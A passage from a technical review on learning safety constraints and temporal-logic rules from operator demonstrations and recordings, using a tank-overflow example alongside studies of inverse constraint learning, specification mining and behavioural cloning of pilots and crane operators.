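A trajectory τ that breaks the constraint has probability zero, and any other has probability exp(β r(τ))/Z, where r(τ) is the total reward, β measures how consistently the expert pursues reward, and Z is the sum of exp(β r) over all permitted trajectories. Forbidding a trajectory that no expert took makes Z smaller, and so makes every trajectory the experts did take more probable. The effect is greatest when the forbidden trajectory has a high reward.

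Suppose that on each of five shifts the tank operators choose between 8 metres, worth £91 an hour, and 9 metres, worth £99, and that β is 0.25 per pound. Without a limit, they would choose 9 metres about 7.4 times as often as 8, and the chance of five shifts in a row at 8 would be about 1 in 42,000. If profit peaked at 8 metres instead, the chance would be about 1 in 5. A limit that rules out 9 metres makes the same record certain in both cases, so the five shifts are strong evidence for a limit if 9 metres is more profitable, but weak evidence if 8 is. The calculation treats the shifts as independent, but if all five crews were following one supervisor's instruction, the record is closer to one choice than to five.

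Scobee and Sastry developed the maximum-likelihood approach for problems with discrete states, and Malik and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. In the neural version, a network gives each trajectory a feasibility score between 0 and 1. Training alternates between finding the behaviour with the highest reward under the current constraint and adjusting the network to make the demonstrations more probable. Liu and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a simulated agent crossing a grid. The agent first plans the direct route. Because the expert took a detour, the algorithm marks part of the direct route as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until the planned route matches the expert's.

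This can make the constraint much too strict. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that if the model gives every reachable state some probability, the fit improves whenever the algorithm forbids a state that the expert didn't visit. The algorithm therefore ends up forbidding everything the expert did not do. In the tank, the best-fitting upper limit is always the highest level on record, so records that reached only 6 metres would give a limit of 6 metres.

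### Optimality conditions and synthetic violations

Calculus offers a more direct test of whether a limit is holding the operator back. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally satisfies. For the tank with a limit of b metres, they are

P′(h) = λ, λ ≥ 0, h ≤ b and λ(h − b) = 0.

λ is the extra profit from raising the limit slightly, in pounds per metre. At 8 metres the slope of the first profit curve is 8 × (9.5 − 8) = 12, so λ is 12. Since λ is not zero, the last equation holds only if h equals b, so the limit is 8 metres. If profit peaks at 8 metres, the slope there is zero and so is λ. The limit could then be anywhere from 8 metres upwards, or there could be no limit.

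Real problems have many time steps, and the equations also link each state to the next. If engineers know the form of a limit but not its value, a program can search for the value that comes closest to satisfying the equations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tests this on four simulated robots, using one demonstration for each and estimating the dynamics from the same demonstration. For a running robot whose true position limit was −3, the method recovered −2.98. For an ant-like robot with the same limit, it recovered −2.05. The ant-like robot's demonstration fitted the optimality equations less well, which suggests that the method is less accurate when the expert is not quite optimal.

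Their main method is for limits whose form is unknown. The chief earlier method that works from a fixed dataset, ICSDICE, also needs recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint. A plant cannot deliberately collect those. Zhang and colleagues generate the missing examples in a model instead:

1. A neural network learns from the safe demonstrations how the system responds to actions.
2. The program takes a stretch of 24 recorded steps, makes 64 copies with random changes to the actions, and simulates each copy in the learned model.
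3. It adds up the reward of each copy, with an estimate of what the expert could still earn from the final state. A quick gain that leaves the system badly placed should therefore not count as an improvement.
4. It keeps the copies that score higher than the expert's own actions and trains a second network, which represents the constraint, to treat them as violations.
5. A version of the KKT conditions, applied to the real demonstrations, helps to put the boundary in a sensible place.

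Zhang and colleagues proved that a higher-scoring copy must break the constraint at some step. The proof assumes that the expert is optimal and that the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. The team did not expect these assumptions to hold in practice, so they checked the copies against the true constraints, which they had kept out of training. Across five simulated robots, between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected copies contained a violation. On one robot with a position limit, no copy was in violation after the first step, but 83 per cent were by the last. A tank has the same kind of delay, because opening the inlet further does not break a limit until the level has risen.

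The method did better than ICSDICE in every safety comparison. Across four mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. On the five robots, controllers trained with the new constraint spent 35 to 97 per cent fewer steps in violation, but they still broke the limit in about 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the robot. Training these controllers, unlike learning the constraint, also used a second dataset that contained violations.

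Both parts of the method were necessary. When Zhang and colleagues used only the synthetic violations, the learned constraint rejected every step in the test data. When they used only the optimality conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five robots.

The reward formula also mattered. When the researchers replaced the true formula with a neural network's estimate, the ant-like robot's violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the estimate to match the slopes of the true reward reduced this to 67, but doing so requires knowing the true reward. An estimate of an operator's goals would probably be worse, because this network learned from exact reward values.

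### What the recordings cannot settle

If the analyst has no model of the goal, the inferred limit may be only the range of values on record. In *Learning Constraints via Demonstration for Safe Planning*, Kuter, Levine and colleagues describe a program that infers limits this way for planners who separate conflicting blocks of airspace. It records the lowest and highest values an expert has used for each property. In their example, one demonstration put the bottom of a block at 34,000 feet, so the program set both the lower and upper bounds to 34,000. A later demonstration at 25,000 feet would reduce the lower bound, but until then the program would report that acceptable altitude as a violation.

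Kuter and colleagues expected the program to be too strict when demonstrations were few, so they also designed a Bayesian version, which starts with a rough distribution of plausible limits and narrows it as demonstrations arrive. The user can choose how cautious the result should be, for example by asking for an upper limit that has a 95 per cent probability of being at least as strict as the true one. Kuter and colleagues suggest basing the starting distribution on typical values given by the expert, so using this version when records are sparse requires an interview.

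Excessive caution causes a related error. Yang and Sibai note that if an expert departs from the rewarding course without a safety reason, the algorithm will treat the states the expert didn't visit as unsafe. A crew will produce a false limit of 7.5 metres if it stops there because the last supervisor liked that level, or because it doesn't know that a higher level brings a greater reward. More recordings of the same crew make the false limit seem more certain, and telling such habits apart from safety rules requires evidence from outside the log. The opposite error can also occur if a crew strays into a dangerous state without harm, because a method that treats every demonstration as safe will mark that state as safe.

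Recordings also reveal little about a limit that nobody approaches. The liquid in the tank might decompose above 90 °C, but if heating it brings no reward and the recordings stop at 40 °C, no trajectory with a higher reward goes towards the danger. The KKT conditions give λ = 0, and judging by the recordings alone, the limit could be anywhere above 40 °C. This problem is probably common with limits that matter only in emergencies.

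Kim and colleagues argue that recovering the true constraint is the wrong goal. Their algorithm pits a search for high-reward behaviour against a search for the constraint that best separates that behaviour from the expert's. They proved that, with enough rounds, the resulting behaviour earns at least as much reward as the expert's and is almost as safe, even if the learned constraint is wrong elsewhere. The guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal. This is a good argument for automating the same task, but an engineer writing a safety specification needs the limit itself, because the specification also has to apply when someone else runs the plant or the task changes.

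### Several tasks and unknown goals

Different tasks can expose different parts of the same limit. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen in which nobody should break a plate, whether making toast or washing up. Their multi-task method gives each task its own reward but requires a single constraint to fit all of them. One expert may have no reason to visit a state that another expert passes through, and the second expert's visit shows that the state is safe.

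One experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that had to cross a maze to reach ten different goals. The algorithm was given the goals but not the walls. With data from one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

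A version of this experiment occurs at a plant whenever prices or products change. Suppose one product is most profitable at 8 metres and another at 9.5, and operators stop at 8 with both. Profit could explain their stopping at 8 with the first product, but stopping there with the second suggests a hidden limit. An analyst could look for such periods in years of existing records. The comparison works only if the profit curve changed while the tank, its contents and the true limit stayed the same, and a new product may well change the limit too.

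Exact recovery requires far more variety than this. Kim and colleagues proved that the constraint is uniquely identifiable, up to scale, if there are as many distinct optimal policies as combinations of state and action. Each policy must be at the constraint's limit, and none may be a mixture of the others. A tank divided into 20 levels with 3 possible actions would need 60 such policies. They also proved a weaker guarantee that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, a learned constraint will work well on average for new tasks from the same source. This guarantee does not cover an emergency unlike anything in the sample.

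All of these multi-task results assume that the rewards are known. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They describe each demonstrated behaviour by its average totals on a few chosen features, such as speed or closeness to other cars. They prove that if the hidden costs are linear in those features, any behaviour whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones is also safe, even if the demonstrators were inefficient. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

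The choice of features determines what such a guarantee means. If the feature is the average tank level, and one crew averages 4 metres and another 8, the method approves any behaviour with an average in between, even if the level briefly reaches a disastrous peak. If the feature is time spent above 8 metres, every crew scores zero and the method approves only behaviour that keeps the level at or below 8. An engineer therefore has to know which quantities matter before running the algorithm. Kim and colleagues object that the method can only mix recorded behaviour, and so may do very badly at a new task. That may be acceptable for a safety limit, but the method does not help operators when a situation forces them outside the recorded range.

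### Confidence and requests for demonstrations

A limit inferred from five shifts should carry less weight than one inferred from five thousand. In the method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, the user chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the algorithm produces a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that probability. When there are few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict and the best behaviour it permits earns little reward. The algorithm can relax the constraint as more demonstrations arrive. The user also states how much reward is acceptable, and the method reports whether there are enough demonstrations to reach it safely.

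For a plant, that report could be more useful than the constraint, because it would warn engineers against basing a rule on too little data. But the method assumes that experts maximise the reward within the constraint, and its confidence level does not account for the chance that this assumption is false. If every crew stops half a metre short of the true limit out of habit, the method will estimate the limit half a metre too low, with high confidence, even from ten thousand shifts of data.

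The quality of demonstrations may matter more than their number. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses the KKT conditions to find the points where a demonstration reaches the hidden limit. From these points it estimates the whole boundary and how uncertain the estimate is at each place. The program then picks an uncertain stretch of the boundary and chooses a start and a goal on either side of it, so that the most efficient route between them should touch that stretch. It requests a demonstration of that route, updates the estimate and repeats.

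In simulations of a simple vehicle with three obstacle shapes, the method classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent when starts and goals were chosen at random. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where a safety limit has to be accurate. Qiu and colleagues also ran the method on a physical robot arm. In all of these tests a computer worked out the demonstrations, so the results don't show how people would respond to such requests.

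It would be too dangerous to ask an operator to run a real tank as close as possible to overflowing. Researchers could ask for this in a training simulator, as long as the simulator is accurate near the limit and operators behave in it as they do at work. Interviewers already do something similar when they ask what would have happened if an operator had left a valve shut. An algorithm could help them choose such questions.

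### How well real operators fit the assumptions

Assuming a known reward is most plausible in a continuous process plant, where the value of the product and the cost of energy are on record. Even there, operators care about things that aren't in the accounts. The workers in Mendoza and colleagues' study reordered steps to save themselves a climb, and an operator may keep a tank low simply to avoid an alarm. An algorithm whose reward included only profit would infer a constraint from both. The reward is harder to specify in surgery, because nobody has a formula for balancing speed, blood loss and long-term recovery. Drivers often want to save time, but they differ in how much discomfort they will accept to do so. Methods that allow unknown rewards therefore suit surgery and driving better.

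The assumption that people behave near-optimally is doubtful when they work under pressure. If Klein and MacGregor are right that experienced commanders usually act on the first workable option, then a better option they did not take is weak evidence of a limit, because they may never have considered it. The assumption is safer for slow decisions that crews repeat every day, such as what level to keep a tank at, because many people have had time to try small improvements and a manager may be pressing them to find more.

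The algorithms also assume that the recordings contain everything the limit depends on. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where a gap that is safe in slow, dense traffic and good weather is too short at high speed in bad weather. If the data omit the weather, a method that takes the smallest recorded gap as the limit will learn the good-weather gap and allow it in bad weather. The inferred rule is then too lax, even though every driver behaved safely. In a plant, the recordings might omit that a pump was under repair or that the next shift was short-staffed.

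These conditions are most likely to hold for a steady, profitable operation that runs close to its limits under several sets of prices. Even then, the algorithm can show only that operators gave up money to stay below 8 metres. Finding out why requires an engineer's analysis of the tank or interviews with the operators, and interviewers can use the inferred limit to decide what to ask about.

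## Algorithms that turn recordings into readable rules

Inverse constraint learning often produces a neural network that scores each state, and an engineer can't read the network to find out what it forbids. Specification mining instead looks for a logical formula that the recorded traces satisfy. A trace is the recording of one episode, such as the tank level and valve position in the minutes after an alarm. The formula can include deadlines and the order of steps, and an engineer can put it into words and compare it with the manual.

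### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Signal temporal logic starts from inequalities such as "the level is at most 8 metres". It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators about time. "Always" (written G, for "globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval. "Eventually" (F, for "finally") requires it to hold at some moment. "Until" (U) requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another becomes true, and that moment has to come within the interval. Three rules for the tank show the notation:

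- G (level ≤ 8): the level never exceeds 8 metres.
- G (alarm → F[0,30] valve open): whenever the alarm sounds, the valve opens within 30 seconds.
- (pump off) U[0,60] (valve open): the pump stays off until the valve opens, which happens within 60 seconds.

The robustness score measures by how much a trace satisfies or breaks a rule. A negative score means that the trace breaks it. For "level ≤ 8", the score at any moment is 8 minus the level. "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose four successive readings are 7.2, 7.4, 7.1 and 6.8 metres. "The level is always at most 8" scores 0.6, because the highest reading is 0.6 metres below the limit, and "the level eventually falls to 7 or below" scores 0.2. For "until", the program checks each moment when the second condition could take over. It takes the lower of the second condition's score at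 that moment and the first condition's lowest score before it, then keeps the highest result.

Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* that the score also measures tolerance to noise. If a trace scores 0.6, errors of less than 0.6 metres in the readings could not change whether it satisfies the rule. But the score measures the distance from breaking the rule, which is a margin of safety only if the rule is right. It is also in the units of the measured quantity, so it doesn't show how many seconds early or late an operator was.

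### Fitting the numbers in a template

*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 mining procedures. In six, the user supplies a template (a rule with some numbers left blank) and the program fills in the numbers. The other nine also search for the rule's structure.

A template for the tank could be "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve opens within p seconds". The program looks for the values of p that make the rule true of every recorded episode. It doesn't have to try every value, because an episode that satisfies the rule with one deadline also satisfies it with any longer deadline. If the rule fails at 30 seconds, every shorter deadline fails too. When a template has several blanks, one test can likewise settle many combinations, as long as changing each number in one direction always makes the rule easier to satisfy.

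Suppose the log contains five alarms, and the operators opened the valve 20, 25, 31, 40 and 55 seconds after them. Any deadline of 55 seconds or more fits all five episodes, but a long one, such as an hour, rules out almost nothing. The program therefore reports the shortest deadline that fits, 55 seconds.

With ordinary inflow the level takes 120 seconds to rise from the alarm at 7 metres to the overflow limit at 8. An upset that triples the net inflow (what flows in minus what flows out) reduces this to 40 seconds. If the level rises steadily and stops rising as soon as the valve opens, each delay leads to these peak levels:

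| Delay before the valve opens | Peak with ordinary inflow | Peak in the upset |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 7.17 m | 7.50 m |
| 25 seconds | 7.21 m | 7.63 m |
| 31 seconds | 7.26 m | 7.78 m |
| 40 seconds | 7.33 m | 8.00 m |
| 55 seconds | 7.46 m | 8.38 m |

The mined rule fits the log, but during an upset an operator could follow it and still let the tank overflow. The operator who took 55 seconds did nothing wrong, since the level was still more than half a metre below the limit. She may have taken her time because she could see that the inflow was normal, and she might have reached the valve in 15 seconds during an upset.

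Adding the inflow to the template does not solve the problem. The new rule might be "if the net inflow is more than twice its usual value when the alarm sounds, the valve opens within q seconds". No recorded alarm meets that condition, and in logic an "if" rule counts as true whenever its condition is false, so every value of q fits the log. An engineer can calculate the 40-second limit from the size of the tank and the rate of the inflow, without any record of what operators did.

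A simulation model could reveal the danger, depending on how the engineer uses it. Bartocci and colleagues describe a loop in which a program fits a rule, searches the model for a run that breaks it, adds that run to the data and fits the rule again. The resulting rule is true of everything the model can do. For the valve, this loop could only lengthen the deadline. The engineer should instead keep the 55-second deadline fixed and search for an inflow that takes the level above 8 metres. That search should find the upset if the model can produce it.

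### Searching for the structure

When nobody knows what form the rule should take, the usual approach is to give a program two sets of traces, one labelled good and the other bad, and have it search for a formula that separates them. Related methods work on plant alarm logs and traffic recordings.

One way to do this is to build a decision tree. As Bartocci and colleagues explain, the user supplies simple templates, such as "x is always below k during this interval". The program tries them with different numbers and chooses the formula that best separates good traces from bad. It then divides the traces into those that satisfy the formula and those that don't, and repeats the process on each group until the groups are almost entirely good or bad, or the tree reaches a set depth. The program joins the conditions along each path from the top of the tree to a "good" group with "and", then joins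 these chains with "or" to produce the final formula, which can be very long.

Nenzi and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of formulas by selection and random change. It begins with a mixture of simple and random formulas, tunes the numbers in each and keeps the better half. To make new formulas, it swaps parts between two of the survivors or changes a part at random, and then repeats the cycle. The score for a formula φ is

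G(φ) = (mean robustness of good traces − mean robustness of bad traces) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

A penalty for length discourages formulas that merely describe the training data.

Their first test used 2,000 synthetic ship tracks, half normal and half anomalous. The genetic search found a formula that made no errors on tracks held back from training, while a decision-tree program misclassified 1 per cent. The formula requires a ship's second coordinate to stay above 22.46 until its first coordinate falls to 31.65 or below. One kind of anomalous ship drops below 22.46 too early, and the other never reaches 31.65. The tree's formula for the same data has about ten nested timed conditions.

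The second test was closer to real operation. It used 288 recorded breaths from one patient on a ventilator, and in half of them the ventilator failed to respond when the patient tried to breathe in. The genetic search misclassified 17 per cent of the breaths and the decision tree 23 per cent. With recordings of whole breaths stretched or squeezed to a standard length, the errors fell to 5 and 7 per cent, but a monitor that has to wait for the end of a breath can't give an early warning. The perfect result on the ships is therefore a poor guide to how well such rules will fit noisy recordings of people.

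Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, searched a library of formulas instead of evolving them. The library is a database of about 10 million short formulas, which places formulas close together if they give similar robustness scores on the same traces. The program estimates where in this space a good rule should lie, retrieves the nearest stored formula, tests it on the labelled data and uses the result to choose where to look next. On five datasets of 70 to 2,000 labelled traces, it took less than 15 seconds and misclassified between 0 and 7 per cent. For the ships it found nearly the same rule as Nenzi and colleagues, with thresholds of 23.19 and 32.56. On all five datasets the mined rules accepted every good trace, so every error was a bad trace accepted as good, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety rule.

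### Learning from good traces alone

The smallest of those datasets included 26 recordings of a robot's collisions. Operator records seldom contain a comparable number of failures. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) notes that obtaining a bad trace can mean, for example, crashing a self-driving car. Most methods still need bad traces. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) treats mining as classifying labelled traces. So does *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026), which acknowledges that failures are hard to observe in safety-critical work and leaves a version for good traces alone to future research.

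Bad traces show the limits of a rule. Suppose the tank's log also contained an upset in which the valve opened after 45 seconds and the tank overflowed. No deadline could separate that episode from the safe one at 55 seconds, so the analyst would realise that something other than the delay matters, which the five good episodes alone don't show.

A program given only good traces can easily find a rule that is true but useless. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) points out that the shortest formula that fits any set of good traces is "true". Choosing the formula with the highest robustness score doesn't help. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues note in *TeLEx* that if x is always above 0 in the recordings, "x is always above −100" scores higher than "x is always above 0" because the traces satisfy it by a wider margin.

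The opposite error is a rule that fits the recordings too closely. "The valve opens after exactly 20, 25, 31, 40 or 55 seconds" is true of the whole log, but an operator who takes 28 seconds will break it. The 2025 survey describes a compromise, which is to limit the length of the formula and look for one that fits every trace and can't be replaced by a stricter formula within the limit that also fits them all.

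Jha and colleagues' program, TeLEx, fills in templates using only good traces. Its modified score is highest when the traces only just satisfy the rule, so the numbers it chooses fit the data closely. Applied to 221 seconds of driving on a Californian road, with the template "whenever the steering angle is beyond 0.2 either way, the speed is at most a", it returned 22.01 in the recording's units. That is roughly the highest speed the driver reached in a turn, and the method cannot distinguish this from the highest safe speed.

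Another of their tests shows that a close fit can reveal a pattern nobody intended as a rule. Two simulated guards each walked towards the nearest intruder, and TeLEx found that they always stayed at least 4.998 units apart. This distance was a side effect of each guard choosing the nearest intruder when there were never more than two, and nobody had programmed it. An engineer who read it as a rule against collisions would be relying on a gap that might disappear if a third intruder arrived.

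Close fitting can also fail outright. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) reports a trial of TeLEx on 20 paths around an obstacle, half passing on each side. With the most detailed of three templates, TeLEx produced a formula that none of the 20 paths satisfied. Testing a formula against its own training data takes little effort and would catch this kind of failure.

One-class methods instead fit a boundary around most of the traces and treat the few outside it as anomalies. Bartocci and colleagues describe a version that aims for few traces outside, a clear gap between those and the rest, and a tight boundary. It needs no labels, but it assumes that anomalies are rare and look different from normal behaviour. For the valve, such a method might set aside the 55-second episode and report a deadline of 40 seconds. This would be closer to the right answer, but only by coincidence, since the log contains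 nothing about the upset. Because of its assumption, the method can also miss a dangerous shortcut that everybody takes, or flag a skilled response to a rare emergency as an anomaly.

### Making bad traces in a simulator

If researchers know the operator's goal and have a model of the system, they can generate substitutes for the missing bad traces, as Zhang and colleagues did. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens trained a simulated agent to reach its goal with no constraints, then labelled the places it visited but the experts avoided as probably forbidden. From these labels, a second program extracted the rule that a location is forbidden if x is below 10.9 and y is above 7.6. The area forbidden by the rule and the true forbidden area overlapped in 0.86 of their combined area. This share fell to 0.67 when 20 per cent of the demonstrators ignored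 the constraint, and to 0.40 when 30 per cent did. That matters for operator records because the chemical workers in Mendoza and colleagues' study reported deviating from procedures about that often.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) extends the idea to rules about time. It adapts Kim and colleagues' contest between a search for a constraint and a search for high-reward behaviour. A genetic search looks for a formula satisfied by every demonstration and broken by as many of the simulated agent's earlier runs as possible. The agent's next runs, which obey that formula, become bad examples for the following round. The researchers provided 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks and 100 for each of two surface-contact tasks, along with the reward, a simulator and measurements relevant to the hidden rule.

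The learned formulas were close to the true ones. On average, 7.8 per cent of runs that obeyed a learned formula broke the true rule, from none in a wiping task to 18.5 per cent in a task that required visiting three areas in order. It was harder to get an agent to obey the formula in unfamiliar settings. When the agent had to insert a peg into holes at new angles, 63.3 per cent of its runs broke the true rule, though mostly by small amounts. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to their training method, which lets the agent accept some violations to gain reward. For most plants, needing a simulator and a known reward is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of demonstrations required.

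### Whether engineers can check the rules

Researchers often justify mining formulas by saying that people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

An experiment tested 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw a simple capture-the-flag game and a rule for one team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that some plan could obey it and still lose. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.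 People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Most of the errors were dangerous, because participants usually recognised valid rules but tended to approve rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. An engineer checking the 55-second valve rule this way would picture an ordinary alarm, see that the tank is safe and approve the rule.

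In *STL*, a follow-up study, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to think about more cases. Some of the 55 participants had to draw example plans before answering, and a computer checked some of those participants' plans against the rule. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people took without significantly improving their answers.

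Some evidence, however, suggests that people can understand temporal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a structured interface to write temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour, and they understood the results. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, an older language without measured quantities or time limits. According to Siu and colleagues, participants in that study made many mistakes when turning English into formulas but did fairly well at turning formulas into English, which is the skill that matters for reading a mined rule.

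These results are compatible, because understanding a rule is easier than judging whether it is safe. Anyone can understand "the valve opens within 55 seconds of the alarm", but an engineer has to think of the upset to see what is wrong with it. Most participants in the two *STL* experiments were members of the public playing an unfamiliar game. Process engineers checking rules for their own plant might do better, but neither experiment tested that. An engineer can at least calculate the consequences of a readable rule, which is much harder with a neural network.

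Showing engineers examples as well as formulas may help. Hurley and colleagues suggest using the robustness score to generate traces that only just satisfy a rule, since these are the most likely to expose a problem. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that finds a trace that satisfies one candidate rule but violates another, then asks the user whether the trace is acceptable. To choose between deadlines of 40 and 55 seconds, such a program could show the tank operator a trace in which the valve opened 50 seconds after the alarm. She might reply that it depends on how fast the tank is filling, which would be more useful than a yes or no because it identifies the quantity missing from the rule.

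## Simulator experiments and comparisons with experts' own rules

A tank operator who explains how she would handle a sudden surge may never have faced one. In a simulator, researchers can give every operator the same surge and record what each one does. They can also test a mined rule by using it to control the simulated plant. The early experiments of this kind tried to turn recordings of skilled people into automatic controllers.

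### Learning to Fly

Behavioural cloning means training a controller to copy the actions an operator took in each recorded situation. In its basic form, a program takes pairs of system states and operator actions from the recording and looks for rules that predict the action from the state. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) reviews several experiments, including *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie, 1992).

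Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, using a mouse as the control stick. Every flight followed the same seven stages, from take-off through two turns to landing. Whenever the pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the aircraft's state, including its altitude, airspeed and the angles of its nose and wings. The 90 flights produced about 90,000 of these records.

The team built a separate autopilot for each person because pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. One may hold a steady altitude with the throttle, while another keeps tilting the nose up and down. For each stage of the flight, the team used a program called C4.5 to learn four decision trees, one for each control. They simplified the trees until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then kept the simplest version that worked. They wrote the code for switching between stages by hand.

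The method produced autopilots that flew very smoothly from take-off to landing. Sammut attributes the smoothness to a "clean-up effect", in which simplifying the trees removes the pilot's inconsistent actions and the corrections that follow lapses of attention. This effect could be a problem in a search for safety rules, though, because a precaution that operators seldom need may look like noise and be removed too.

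A threshold in a cloned rule can be far from any value the operator was aiming for. The take-off rule cloned from one pilot's logs was to pull the nose up sharply once the aircraft was moving, until the nose reached 4 degrees. When the autopilot followed this rule, the nose usually rose to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own habit, because the autopilot included a delay to imitate human reaction time. An engineer who saw only the rule might mistake 4 degrees for a limit. The researchers had to estimate the delay, since a log doesn't record what prompted an action or when the pilot noticed it.

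### The container crane

In 1994, Urbančič and Bratko applied the same idea to a container crane. The operator must move a load hanging by a rope from a trolley and set it down without letting it swing. The simulator used the dimensions of real cranes in the Slovenian port of Koper. Sammut describes two groups of six volunteers. One group saw a picture of the crane, while the other saw only the values of six variables and did not know they were controlling a crane. Both groups did equally well.

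This result suggests that records of skilled control may not contain deliberate safety rules. A person who doesn't know that the moving bars represent a crane cannot be trying to keep the load away from people on the dock. Their recordings could be used to train a controller to stop the swing, but any safety rule in them would be there by accident.

The researchers trained regression trees, which predict the amount of force instead of choosing from a few categories. Some clones outperformed the operators they had learned from. The cautious operators' recordings were the most useful, because the trees could not easily reproduce the fast operators' exact timing when cancelling a wide swing.

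According to Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, typically well under half of the clones that researchers generated could do their task at all, and small changes to the task easily disrupted those that could.

### Why small errors compound

A clone's mistakes take it into situations the operator avoided. Suppose a cloned tank controller opens the valve slightly too late, and the level drifts to 7.9 metres. If no operator ever let the level get that high, the clone has no example to follow, so its next action may be worse and raise the level further. An operator who made the same mistake would notice and correct it.

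The effect grows quickly with the length of the task. If a clone has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each decision and never recovers from its first mistake, it would spend an average of about 37 out of 100 decisions in unfamiliar situations, or about 114 out of 200. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly triples the number. A controller with the same error rate that corrected each mistake at once would go wrong only about once in 100 decisions, or twice in 200. Both controllers would score 99 per cent if tested against recorded decisions one at a time, so researchers have to let clones run the simulator to see the difference.

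Sammut notes that in straight and level flight through still air, a pilot who has reached the right height and heading need do nothing more, so the log has too few examples of recovery to learn from. Later work by Arentz added random disturbances such as turbulence to the training flights, and the resulting rules coped much better with changing conditions. Logs of rough shifts should likewise be more informative than logs of quiet ones, even if the rough shifts include no real emergency.

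A factory experiment that Sammut reviews is consistent with this. Kerr and Kibira cloned a human scheduler who assigned workers on a simulated telephone production line. They recorded the scheduler's decisions over 200 shifts, including responses to breakdowns and sudden staff shortages. In 25 test shifts with random variations, the clone produced more than a scheduling program built with conventional optimisation and did at least as well as the human scheduler.

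### Separating goals from actions

Basic clones also did not represent what the operator was trying to achieve. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes GRAIL, a method that learns two sets of rules. One set predicts what each control does to the aircraft, and the other describes what the pilot is aiming for, such as a nose angle at a given height and distance from the runway. The controller works out the current aim and picks an action that should achieve it.

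This cut the take-off rules from 221 lines of code to 65, and GRAIL needed one recorded flight instead of 30. The landing rules shrank from 8,542 lines to 680. Checking 680 lines against a flight manual would still be slow, but checking 8,542 would be unrealistic. However, GRAIL had not yet matched the older method's performance. It made a reasonable approach to the runway but had not landed.

Suc and Bratko went further with the crane, using a recording from the fastest operator. Their program looked for an equation linking the trolley's speed to the rest of the crane's state, and found

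v = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ,

where v is the speed the operator seemed to want, X is the trolley's position (0 at the start and 60 at the goal) and φ is the angle of the rope. They then discarded the numbers and kept only the directions. The desired speed rises with the rope angle. It also rises with position until about the middle of the journey, and then falls. These are qualitative constraints, which say whether one quantity should go up or down with another but not by how much. The first one is the operator's technique for damping the swing.

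To find out how much the exact numbers mattered, the researchers generated 90 different strategies that obeyed these constraints, using random curves and some basic facts about the task. Seventy-five of them delivered the load within the three-minute limit. With simpler curves and more knowledge of the task, including a requirement to travel fast, all 180 strategies succeeded, taking 48 seconds on average, compared with 51 seconds for the best human run. In a further test with altered starting positions and rope angles, 162 of 180 runs with the random curves succeeded.

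This is good evidence that the constraints capture something general about the task. To test whether they are also necessary for safety, the researchers would have had to run strategies that broke the rope-angle rule and see whether the load swung dangerously. They scored strategies mainly on whether they finished in time, so they would also have needed a different measure. Such a test would be irresponsible on a loaded crane but is easy to run in the simulator.

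### Rules that experts wrote themselves

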